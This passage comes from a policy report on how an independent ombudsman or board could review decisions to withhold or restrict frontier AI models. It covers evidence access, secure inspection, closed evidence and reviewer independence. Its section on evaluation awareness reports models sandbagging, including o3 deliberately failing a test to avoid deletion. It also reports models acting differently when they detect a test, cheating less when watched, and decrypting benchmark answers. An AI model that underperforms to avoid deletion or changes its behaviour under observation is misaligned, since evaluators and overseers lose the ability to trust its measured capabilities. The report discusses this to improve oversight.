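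The limits on what the Board may review are a more serious problem. For years it reviewed decisions about individual posts but not the closing of accounts. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) describes its first review of an account closure, about five years after the Board began work. The Board also could not stop Meta from ending its US fact-checking programme in January 2025, though it later criticised Meta for announcing the change hastily. Yoshino admits that members see Meta's operations only through a "keyhole". An AI company could let a board correct small errors in its partner list but not review the decision to withhold the model.

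The Board also depends on Meta for money. PC Gamer's *Meta-funded regulator for AI disinformation on Meta's platform comes under fire* reports that Meta had given it $280 million over five years and that one critic dismissed the Board as "PR spin". Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that Meta had cut the budget, was referring fewer cases and might stop paying after 2028. In May 2026 Meta agreed to add enough money to fund the Board through 2028, an amount that MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* puts at $13 million. Meta's previous commitment was at least $30 million a year for three years.

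There is no sign that members have softened their decisions to please Meta. But a company can weaken a board without interfering in individual cases, by giving it less money and less work.

### What success rates can show

Appeals Centre Europe is a useful fourth comparison. It handles social media users' disputes under EU law but can only advise the platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026.

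| Body | Power | Caseload | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Ombudsperson | Recommends, and removal follows by default | 102 cases decided by September 2024 | 70% |
| Classification appeals panel | Orders release, subject to the president | 88 documents in fiscal 2019 | 53%, at least in part |
| Oversight Board | Orders on posts, advice on rules | 65 decisions in 2024 | At least 48% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | Advises | More than 24,000 disputes in a year, over half of them eligible | Disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases where it could see the content |

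The Oversight Board's figure is a minimum because it includes only the 31 summary decisions, in which Meta reversed itself after the Board pointed out a post.

People appeal when they think they can win, so the success rates of appeals don't show that the UN makes worse decisions than Meta, or that any of these organisations is wrong more than half the time. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) describes how a small group of researchers dominates the US declassification appeals. These researchers presumably know which documents are worth appealing. The Oversight Board picks cases that raise difficult questions, and the UN Ombudsperson often has new information from a petitioner who had not been heard before.

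The share of appeals that succeed can be much higher than the share of refusals that were wrong. Suppose a developer refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. Forty of those 50 appeal, and so do 40 of the 950 whom it rightly refused. A reviewer who makes no mistakes would overturn half of the appeals, although only 5% of the refusals were wrong.

A low rate of successful appeals is equally ambiguous, because the developer may be careful or the reviewer may be timid. An ombudsman could better estimate how often the developer makes mistakes by examining a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. If the ombudsman found two errors in a sample of 100, the developer's procedure would look fairly sound, even if many appeals had succeeded.

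### The Privacy Shield ombudsperson

A badly designed ombudsman can do harm by making an unreviewed decision look reviewed. The Privacy Shield, which took effect in 2016, let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States. Many Europeans worried that US intelligence agencies would read it, so the US government gave a senior State Department official the extra job of handling their complaints. This ombudsperson would tell complainants only that the agencies had obeyed the law, or that they had broken it and fixed the problem, but never whether anyone had spied on them.

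The EU's Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield in July 2020 (*Schrems II*), partly because of flaws in this office. The ombudsperson reported to the secretary of state and had no special protection against dismissal, so the judges doubted that the office was independent of the government. They also found nothing to show that its decisions could bind the intelligence agencies. The US government had promised that the agencies would correct any violations the ombudsperson found, but complainants could not enforce that promise.

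An ombudsman inside the Commerce Department who reported to Lutnick would have the same defects. Better procedures would not fix them, because they come from who can dismiss the ombudsman and who may ignore the findings.

The court was enforcing the right to an effective remedy, which the EU guarantees to people whose legal rights have been violated, so the ruling doesn't mean that every ombudsman needs binding powers. A bank has no general right to buy Mythos, so a recommendation may be all it can reasonably expect. A company has a stronger case for a binding decision when the government stops it from selling or using a lawful product.

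The US government replaced the ombudsperson in 2022 with a Data Protection Review Court. Its judges come from outside the government, officials can remove them only for good cause, and their decisions bind the intelligence agencies. The EU's General Court upheld the new system in September 2025. The US example shows that a government can accept binding review of secret decisions if it has enough to gain, here the flow of commercial data from Europe.

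### Boards for AI companies

Members of the Oversight Board have been the strongest advocates of similar boards for AI. They know the work, but they also have a stake in it. Bell notes in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (2026) that the Board is trying to extend its influence beyond Meta. According to Platformer, one possibility is a new body to do similar work for other technology companies.

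Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up independent bodies that rule on specific decisions and publish their reasoning. Members would serve fixed, staggered terms and be removable only for cause, and the company could not take back its funding. Some rulings would be binding and others advisory, but the company would have to respond publicly to all of them. Each body would judge the company against standards the company could not change for its own convenience, such as its published commitments or international human rights law.

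Published commitments would work well as a standard for reviewing access decisions, if the developer has made any. For example, a board could ask whether a rejected maker of hospital software met Anthropic's June test for Glasswing partners, which requires that an attack on their code could be catastrophic. In April, the board would have had few such commitments to apply.

Human rights law would help less. It forbids discrimination and requires restrictions on certain rights to be proportionate, but it offers little guidance on whether one hospital's need to repair its software outweighs the risk of a leak. A board would also need members who could assess that risk. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of the Oversight Board calls for such bodies to include engineers and other specialists alongside lawyers, and to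 be able to act before harm occurs, without waiting for individual cases.

Suzanne Nossel, another member, argues from the user's position. In January 2026 Anthropic published a "constitution", a long description of the values it wants its Claude models to have. In *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel objects that the document gives users no rights, no appeal and no outside review. She wants users to have clear rules, explanations of decisions that materially affect them, and ways to contest harmful answers and unexplained refusals.

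Nossel mainly means Claude's refusals to answer questions, but these can amount to restrictions on access. A security researcher whose harmless requests Fable 5 keeps blocking is in much the same position as one whom Anthropic has denied access to a less restricted model. An ombudsman could take complaints from both. Nossel would also have Claude explain whether its answer was the least restrictive option, and this is a good question to ask developers that withhold models too.

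The full Oversight Board addressed AI companies on 1 October in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to Sina Finance (2026), the letter called for oversight bodies that have diverse members, are independent of the companies they oversee, and do not work in isolation.

Developers may not want such a board until a crisis forces them to accept one. Yoshino expects this because Meta's board began that way. He also tried to recruit other companies to the Oversight Board, but they declined because they worried about confidentiality, did not want to give Meta the credit, and could read the Board's published opinions for free. If Anthropic founded a board, OpenAI would have the same reasons not to join.

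Yoshino concludes that a board founded by one company will probably serve only that company, although he would have preferred the Oversight Board to have several funders from the start. That would weaken review of access decisions, because the reviewer could not compare one developer's unreleased models with another's. A legislature could solve the problem by requiring every frontier developer to accept the same ombudsman.

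### Researchers who lose access

Independent researchers have a particular need for appeals. They often test a model by trying to make it misbehave, which the developer's monitoring systems can flag as an attack, and the developer may then suspend their accounts. A researcher who is refused access after publishing embarrassing results may also suspect that the refusal is a punishment but have no way to find out.

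In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers make two commitments to researchers who work in good faith and follow rules on disclosing the flaws they find: not to take legal action against them, and not to suspend their accounts for such work. To keep developers from choosing only friendly researchers, independent reviewers would assess applications and appeals, or trusted bodies such as universities would decide who qualifies.

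The main addition since the 2022 plan for a foundation models review board is help for researchers who lost their access. These cases are easier to review because the developer's records show what the researcher did. A suspension would be hard to defend if the researcher found a way around the safeguards and reported it privately, as the rules require.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues focused mostly on models the public could already use. With a restricted model like Mythos Preview, a reviewer who wrongly trusted an applicant could give a criminal a powerful hacking tool. An ombudsman could therefore recommend less than full access, such as letting the researcher work on the developer's premises or send in tests for the developer's staff to run while an outsider watched. A developer that refused even these arrangements would need a better reason than the model's danger.

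### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's committee

Anthropic and OpenAI already have internal bodies meant to put the public interest ahead of profit, but neither is known to hear complaints from customers or researchers.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses members of the company's board of directors and advises its leaders, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. Its appointees now hold a majority of the seats, which gives the Trust considerable power over the company but only indirect power over a release. Under Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy, which the company has since rewritten, the chief executive and one other officer made the final decision on whether safeguards were adequate, and had to share it with the board and the Trust before deployment. The trustees could presumably object to a release or a refusal to release, and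 in time appoint directors who agreed with them.

Outsiders can't judge how well the Trust works. Yoshino and Lemos praise it as innovative but note that its governing agreement was not public when they wrote in July. Trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders have little-understood powers to override them. A trustee who wanted a second term might hesitate to oppose the company, depending on who decides reappointments.

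OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct authority. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a launch until its safety concerns were resolved. In October 2025 the company agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the committee could require safety measures, including halting a release. But nothing OpenAI has announced suggests that the committee can make the company widen access to a model the committee considers safe.

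Just Security notes that the committee's decisions are not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee thought the June preview of GPT-5.6 was too narrow, too wide or about right. Kevin Frazier, who hosted the podcast with Yoshino, wants AI companies to publish charts showing who takes part in major decisions. Publishing them would take little effort, and a reviewer could use them to identify whom to interview.

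Formal power can also fail when someone uses it. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Klonick cited the episode when asking whether Anthropic's Trust would do better in a real conflict. A dispute over one bank's access would be much less dramatic, so the trustees might find it easier to insist.

Anthropic's trustees choose most of its directors. If the company rejected an ombudsman's recommendation, the ombudsman could send the trustees the file and disclose publicly that they had it. The trustees would not need the power to order a release, because the directors could ask the chief executive to explain the refusal.

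## Giving the reviewer confidential evidence

The reviewer of an access decision has to see the evidence behind it, and most of that evidence is secret. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, the security researcher Thorsten Holz points out that nobody outside the companies involved could have discovered or verified the hacking incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026. A bank that is refused access to a model likewise can't discover or verify the developer's reasons on its own.

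### What the reviewer needs to see

| Evidence | Who holds it | Why they guard it |
|---|---|---|
| Test results, including failed attempts | The developer, outside testers and government institutes | They can reveal attack methods and help competitors |
| The model, with and without its safeguards | The developer | A thief could copy it, and the unprotected version would help attackers |
| Threat intelligence | Intelligence agencies and some security companies | It can expose informants and methods of spying |
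| Security arrangements | The developer and its customers | They would show a thief where to look for weaknesses |
| Names of those admitted and refused, with reasons | The developer, and the government if it approves names | Applications contain customers' secrets, and the choices may be embarrassing |
| Internal discussion of motives | Executives and officials | It can include legal advice, business plans and frank remarks |

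Security arrangements matter because a developer that can't protect a model from theft has a good reason to keep the number of users small. Internal discussions help show whether the stated reason for a restriction was the real one. For example, they could help show whether White House officials who opposed wider access to Mythos Preview were worried about leaks or about computing power. The reviewer can usually do without the lawyers' advice and ask for the rest.

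Few cases need all six kinds of evidence, and a narrow request is harder to refuse. If a bank complains that Anthropic accepted a very similar bank, the reviewer has to compare two applications and may not need access to the model. For the June order, the reviewer would have needed the Amazon researchers' report, any intelligence about foreign militaries, and access to Fable 5 with and without its safeguards.

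Some evidence may belong to a company that is not a party to the dispute, as Amazon's report did, so the reviewer's right to demand documents should also cover third parties.

### Levels of access to the model

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access for outside evaluators, each combining access to the model with information about it and time to study it. These differ from the assurance levels for audits, which describe how much confidence an audit's result deserves.

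The first level is "black-box" access. Evaluators send the model requests and read its answers, but can't see how the model produces them. They can learn a lot this way, because they get a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests, can switch the safety filters on and off, and can read the reasoning the model writes before it answers. This level would have been enough to settle most of the technical dispute in June.

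"Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings. The evaluator can see how likely the model was to choose each possible next word, which gives a better estimate of how often a rare, dangerous answer would appear. The evaluator can also train the model further on chosen examples to bring out abilities that ordinary requests don't reveal. This access would help a reviewer distinguish a strong safeguard from one that has only withstood the attacks tried so far.

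With "white-box" access, the evaluator can examine the model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer), inspect the safety filters directly, and read the developer's full internal test reports. This level of access is the best for finding hidden abilities, but Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried it on a closed model by January 2026.

How much access the reviewer needs depends on which claim it is checking. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks through ordinary queries (black-box access), and published the results three days before Lutnick's letter. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, but METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. The tests concerned automating research rather than hacking, but in both kinds of test a failure is weaker evidence than a success.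 Black-box access might therefore be enough to confirm Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was dangerous, but proving that it was less dangerous than Anthropic said would require deeper access.

Charnock and colleagues recommend at least 20 business days of access at every level, a figure they take from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. METR (2026) had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 before the model's September launch. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. The June order lasted less than 20 business days (four weeks), which is another reason to arrange access before any dispute begins.

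### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately hide what it can do. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers gave o3, an OpenAI model, a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score.

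Frontier models are now quite good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The researchers measured only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it notices one unprompted and acts on it.

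An evaluator who reads a model's written reasoning will catch only some of this awareness of being tested. O'Brien reports that in UK AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that when Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internals, it found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words.

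A model's awareness of being tested can also change what it does. Apollo Research reports that when researchers removed reasoning about tests from o3's written thoughts, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In November 2026, peralice tested this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* by adding one line to a task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of its behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

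Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company said little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse. A reviewer would need to ask Anthropic for that information.

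Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more capable than it is. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers. A reviewer should therefore check how a model succeeded as well as how often.

For access decisions, the worst case is a model that hides a dangerous ability and so makes a sensible restriction look unnecessary. This problem is smaller when the dispute is about hacking by human users. A working attack on real software is hard to fake, and a tester doesn't have to rely on the model's good behaviour to check whether a separate filter blocks a request. Evaluation awareness matters more if the developer or government fears that the model will act against its users' wishes.

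Developers can partly suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested by altering its activations during the test. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw some increase in certain kinds of bad behaviour. Apollo Research argues that when a company uses such tools itself, outside evaluators should get equivalent ones. Apollo carries out such evaluations, so it would benefit, but it is asking only for tools the company has already built.

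The reviewer can also check records of real use. In its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. A withheld model has no such public record, so the reviewer should ask to see how the chosen partners have used it.

### Inspecting the model securely

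Deeper access gives the reviewer better evidence, but it also gives a thief more to steal. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, drew on the views of 39 experts. They identify seven risks:

- theft of the model
- theft of the knowledge needed to build a similar one
- tampering with the model
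- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive information
- stolen login details
- access that continues after the work has ended

Google supported the project, and the report deals with private evaluators, not government regulators.

Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access. They rate access to ordinary queries and test results as the least risky overall, but still consider accidental exposure of test results a high risk. A reviewer who never uses the model could therefore do damage by accidentally revealing a list of its weaknesses. Sharing a model with approved researchers can also lead to the model itself being leaked. In 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to selected researchers, and somebody soon posted the whole model online.

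Most of the report's safeguards are already common in other kinds of computer security. The developer provides an isolated system from which nobody can export the model, requires physical security keys and sets accounts to expire automatically. Both sides screen staff, log each session and agree on when the evaluator must destroy its data. Charnock and colleagues add supervised reading rooms for documents. A reviewer could work at the developer's offices, with the model still on the developer's servers, and take away only notes that somebody has checked for secrets.

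These safeguards need two changes when the evaluator is judging the company. First, session logs would show the developer what the reviewer suspects, so a third party should keep them and open them only if someone suspects a leak. Second, the reviewer must know it is testing the right model, because developers often change a model in the weeks before release. The developer should record a cryptographic hash of the model and its safeguards on the day of the decision, so the reviewer can check for later changes.

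### Evidence that one side cannot see

Closed evidence is evidence that the reviewer sees but the public, and sometimes the affected party, does not. Secure inspection protects evidence from theft, but it does not make the review fair to a company that loses because of evidence it never saw. Courts have several ways of handling closed evidence.

The most direct way to give the reviewer confidential evidence is to grant security clearances to the reviewer and the parties' lawyers. Lawyers for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay have read classified files in a secure building near Washington, but they may not share the contents with their clients. The main objection is that the government grants clearances and can take them away. In 2025 President Trump ordered officials to suspend clearances at several law firms that had acted for his opponents. A reviewer of restriction orders would need members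 who already hold clearances, and a law that stops officials from cancelling them without good cause.

Reading commercial secrets does not require a security clearance. In US trade disputes, outside lawyers can read a rival company's confidential figures if they promise not to share the figures with their clients. A bank's lawyer could examine Anthropic's list of refused applicants on the same terms.

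A judge can also inspect the evidence alone. Few people then see it, but the judge hears only one side's explanation of it. A judge reading the Amazon report might not think to ask whether older models could find the same flaws, which was the first thing Anthropic checked.

An unclassified summary lets the affected party answer at least part of the case. *Ralls* gives a company a right to the unclassified evidence itself. In *Al Haramain* (2011), another US appeals court went a little further, holding that the Treasury had violated a charity's rights by using classified evidence against it without trying to provide a summary or let a cleared lawyer see the material. But the side that wants secrecy normally writes the summary. A sentence about the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence would have given Anthropic almost nothing to rebut.

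Special advocates are meant to fill this gap. They are security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue on behalf of a party who can't see it. Britain introduced them in 1997 for deportation cases involving national security, after the European Court of Human Rights found the previous procedure inadequate. Once special advocates have read the secret evidence, they normally need permission to discuss the case with the person they represent, so they may never learn of an innocent explanation that this person could easily have given.

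British experience supports this objection. In 2009 the European court and then the House of Lords ruled that people must know enough about the allegations against them to give their special advocate useful instructions. The British government then dropped at least two orders restricting terrorism suspects rather than disclose more. In 2011 most of the country's special advocates told the government that closed hearings were "inherently unfair" and that they had no practical way to call their own experts.

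Special advocates can still make a difference. Canada adopted a similar system in 2008, and the next year a judge quashed the government's security case against a Syrian man, Hassan Almrei, after special advocates challenged the secret evidence. The US government has also accepted the idea for one court, the Data Protection Review Court, which appoints a special advocate for each complaint it hears.

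In a dispute like the one in June, a special advocate would need an engineer with a security clearance and a way to send the developer questions that the reviewer has approved. But the developer should see technical evidence about its own model directly, because there is little reason to hide a weakness in Fable 5 from the company that has to repair it. The special advocate would then handle only intelligence about foreign users, which Anthropic's engineers could probably say less about.

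### From the request to the published summary

The reviewer should begin by sending a written request to the developer, the government and any third party with relevant evidence. The request should link each item to a question in the case, and all recipients should have to preserve their records from the day it is sent.

Forty-eight hours is a reasonable deadline for officials to give the reviewer the evidence behind a restriction order, because they should already have it. A developer that decides to withhold a model could have a week. Anyone holding evidence could ask for a more secure form of inspection, but could not use that request to avoid inspection.

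Refusing to give the reviewer evidence has to carry a penalty, or the reviewer will be as easy to turn away as UK AISI was over Mythos 5.1. A daily fine would work for developers and other companies, but it would achieve little against a government department, which would pay with public money. If the department that issued a restriction order refuses to produce its evidence, the order should lapse.

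The reviewer should also draw a limited conclusion from the refusal. If a party could have shown the evidence safely but refused, the reviewer should assume that the evidence would not have helped that party on that point. In the earlier example, the probability of serious misuse was between 1% and 5%. If the government withheld intelligence that might narrow this range, the reviewer should use 1%, and the order would fail. If the developer refused to let anyone test its safeguards, the reviewer should use 5%, and the order would stand. When a developer refuses to show why it withheld a model, the reviewer can report that the safety reason is unsupported, but not that the model is safe.

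Some refusals do not justify this inference. Neither Anthropic nor the government should suffer because Amazon will not hand over a document that only it has. An intelligence agency may also have promised an ally not to share a report. In such cases the reviewer should treat the point as unproved and decide it against the party that bears the burden of proof.

Drawing these inferences in the United States would probably require a new law. After a military plane crashed in Georgia in 1948, the widows of three civilians sued. The Air Force refused to show the accident report even to the judge, so he treated its negligence as proved. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment on board.

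Once the evidence is available, the reviewer inspects it under the safeguards above, hears from any special advocate, writes its decision and then publishes a summary. The parties should be able to mark secrets for removal but not rewrite the text, as Anthropic could with METR's summary on Mythos 5.1. The reviewer should have the final say on commercial redactions. If a classified passage is removed, the reviewer should at least be able to say publicly that it disagrees.

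METR has already tried parts of this. When it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it judged that the company's redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. In its later review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, METR tried to indicate which of its conclusions relied on non-public evidence, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep that evidence private. A reviewer of access decisions should assess whether evidence was rightly kept private and indicate which conclusions rely on it. The reviewer should also list every item it was refused and what it inferred from each refusal.

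## Appointing and paying the reviewer so that neither developers nor government control it

A reviewer that sees all the evidence can still gradually come to serve the developers it reviews or the government that appointed it. This is known as capture, and it seldom involves a bribe. An assessor who wants another contract, or an official who wants to keep a job, can repeatedly decide close questions in favour of the developer or government without feeling dishonest.

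### How reviewers lose their independence

The simplest way to gain control over a reviewer is through its pay. A developer that chooses and pays its own reviewer can choose another one next time, which gives the reviewer a reason to please it. This pressure can work for or against wider access, because a developer that has withheld a model wants it found dangerous, while one fighting a restriction order wants it found safe. A government that sets the reviewer's budget every year has similar power.

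The hope of a later job may influence reviewers more gradually. Frontier developers can pay far more than public bodies, so a tester who hopes to work for one has a reason not to embarrass it. A lawyer on the same panel who hopes to become a judge or run an agency has a similar reason not to embarrass the president.

Reviewers may have a conflict of interest when judging a former employer, but excluding people because of past jobs can also be a form of political control. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the Trump administration replaced Colin Burns, its first choice to lead CAISI, because he had once worked for Anthropic. The administration was feuding with Anthropic, so outsiders can't tell whether it was guarding against a conflict of interest or punishing his association with the company. A rule that kept former employees of any developer out of that developer's cases would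 be easier to defend.

A reviewer also depends on whoever holds the evidence. METR has admitted that its need for good relations with AI companies affected some of its judgments. Officials can exert similar influence by sharing more secret intelligence with a panel they trust than with one that has criticised them.

A shared outlook can bias reviewers even when nobody rewards them. Many evaluators know the developers' staff socially or worry about the same dangers. Former intelligence officers would have a different bias, because they have spent their careers taking foreign threats seriously. Either group may be right in a particular case, but a panel drawn entirely from one of them would have nobody to raise the obvious objections.

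Political appointment and dismissal are the fastest way to gain control of a reviewer. A developer that pays the reviewer's fees might need years to make it more lenient, while a president with the power to dismiss its members can replace them in a day. The members who remain will also see that they could be dismissed for a decision the president dislikes.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that better incentives can make a reviewer more honest comes from a two-year experiment on factory audits in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

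Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to get a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the study chose and paid its own private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. The regulator certified the auditors and could disqualify them for false reports, and an audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper audit usually cost, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

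The researchers studied all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They placed about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for proper measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
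- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked a sample of those plants, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles from boiler chimneys, auditors put 93% of plants within the limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious.

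The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. The same audit firms reported more truthfully under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms. But the improvement was incomplete, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings under the new system still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

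Average emissions from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Those plants had good reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to roughly 10% of the plants. A reviewer of access decisions that can only give advice should not expect developers to respond the same way.

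Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

Two further differences limit the comparison with AI. An engineer could repeat the auditors' measurements a few days later, but no instrument can measure whether a worldwide shutdown of Fable 5 was proportionate. The regulator in the experiment was also willing to test a more truthful system, whereas the government is a party to the dispute when a reviewer judges a restriction order. Paying reviewers from a central fund run by the Commerce Department would only move control of their pay from one interested party to another. The Gujarat results are therefore strong evidence against letting developers pay their reviewers directly, but they provide little evidence about how to protect a reviewer from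 the state.

### Credit ratings

Research on credit ratings points to the same mechanism. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower often pays for the judgment. Duflo and colleagues summarise a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

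This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the two agencies may have differed in other ways. But it is unlikely that those differences happened to grow along with the first agency's commercial interest.

Another 2011 study they cite, by Griffin and Tang, found that within a single rating agency, the team that monitored certain complex securities judged them more accurately than the team closer to selling ratings. Separating a reviewer's judges from the staff who raise its money may therefore help, even within the same organisation.

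### Applying the evidence to AI reviewers

Some current proposals resemble the old system in Gujarat. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would hire its own verification organisation from those the government had licensed. Gujarat also licensed its auditors and threatened to disqualify dishonest ones, but false reporting was still widespread. A simple improvement would be to have someone other than the developer assign the organisation and to pay it from a common fund.

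Random assignment is harder with only a few qualified teams, but still possible. A clerk could draw one from the teams with no conflict of interest in the case. Either side could object to a team for a stated reason, but neither could choose the team.

Back-checks would need a different design because there will be so few cases. If a reviewer hears five cases a year, a 20% sample is one case. It would be better for a second team to repeat the most important technical tests in every case. For questions of judgment, a second panel could occasionally decide the same case without seeing the first panel's opinion. A panel that repeatedly favoured the same developer or department more than other panels did would deserve a closer look, though disagreement alone would not prove that either panel was wrong.

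The auditors earned more when their readings matched an engineer's. Paying for accuracy this way would be a mistake for questions of judgment, because panel members who earned more for agreeing with each other would have a reason to suppress an unpopular but correct opinion.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

For about 90 years, Congress's standard way to protect a US regulator from the president was to create a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for specific reasons, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

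Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without citing any of the reasons the law allowed. Both sued. According to Mayer Brown (2026), Bedoya later resigned and a trial judge ordered Slaughter reinstated, but the Supreme Court suspended that order and took the case.

On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled six to three for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive", according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, accused the majority of raising the president above "his once-coequal branches".

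In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court did allow a narrow restriction on dismissing Federal Reserve governors because of the historical tradition of independent monetary policy (Jones Day, 2026). An AI regulator has no comparable history.

Congress could still give the members of an AI review commission fixed terms, but if the commission exercised executive power, the president could dismiss them as soon as they ruled against one of his orders. The same problem affects a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he wants an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration, able to block a model's release from its first day. Such an agency would now answer to a president whose administration has already taken two of Anthropic's models offline.

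Federal judges are still protected from dismissal by the president. The president also cannot simply dismiss the Comptroller General, who runs Congress's audit agency, the GAO. But the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not give executive powers to an officer it can remove, such as the Comptroller General. The GAO could therefore investigate a restriction order and publish its opinion, but could not lift the order.

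It is less clear whether Congress could protect members of a new, purely advisory body from removal, since Roberts's argument depended on the FTC's use of executive power. The executive branch's own rules protect the judges of the Data Protection Review Court, which hears Europeans' complaints about US surveillance. A president could repeal those rules, although that might end the data agreement with Europe that American companies use.

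### An industry-funded body modelled on FINRA

Another option is to put the body outside the government. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The industry pays for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. Lawyers call this kind of body a self-regulatory organisation.

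Mark Thomas, a Harvard law graduate who has worked in technology and government, proposed an AI equivalent of FINRA in April 2026. In June Google proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own version, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Thomas (2026) then set out the details of his proposal in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*.

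| | Hassabis | Google | Treasury plan, as reported | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Independent directors and industry representatives, in unspecified numbers | Not reported | Independent members outnumber industry members by two or three |
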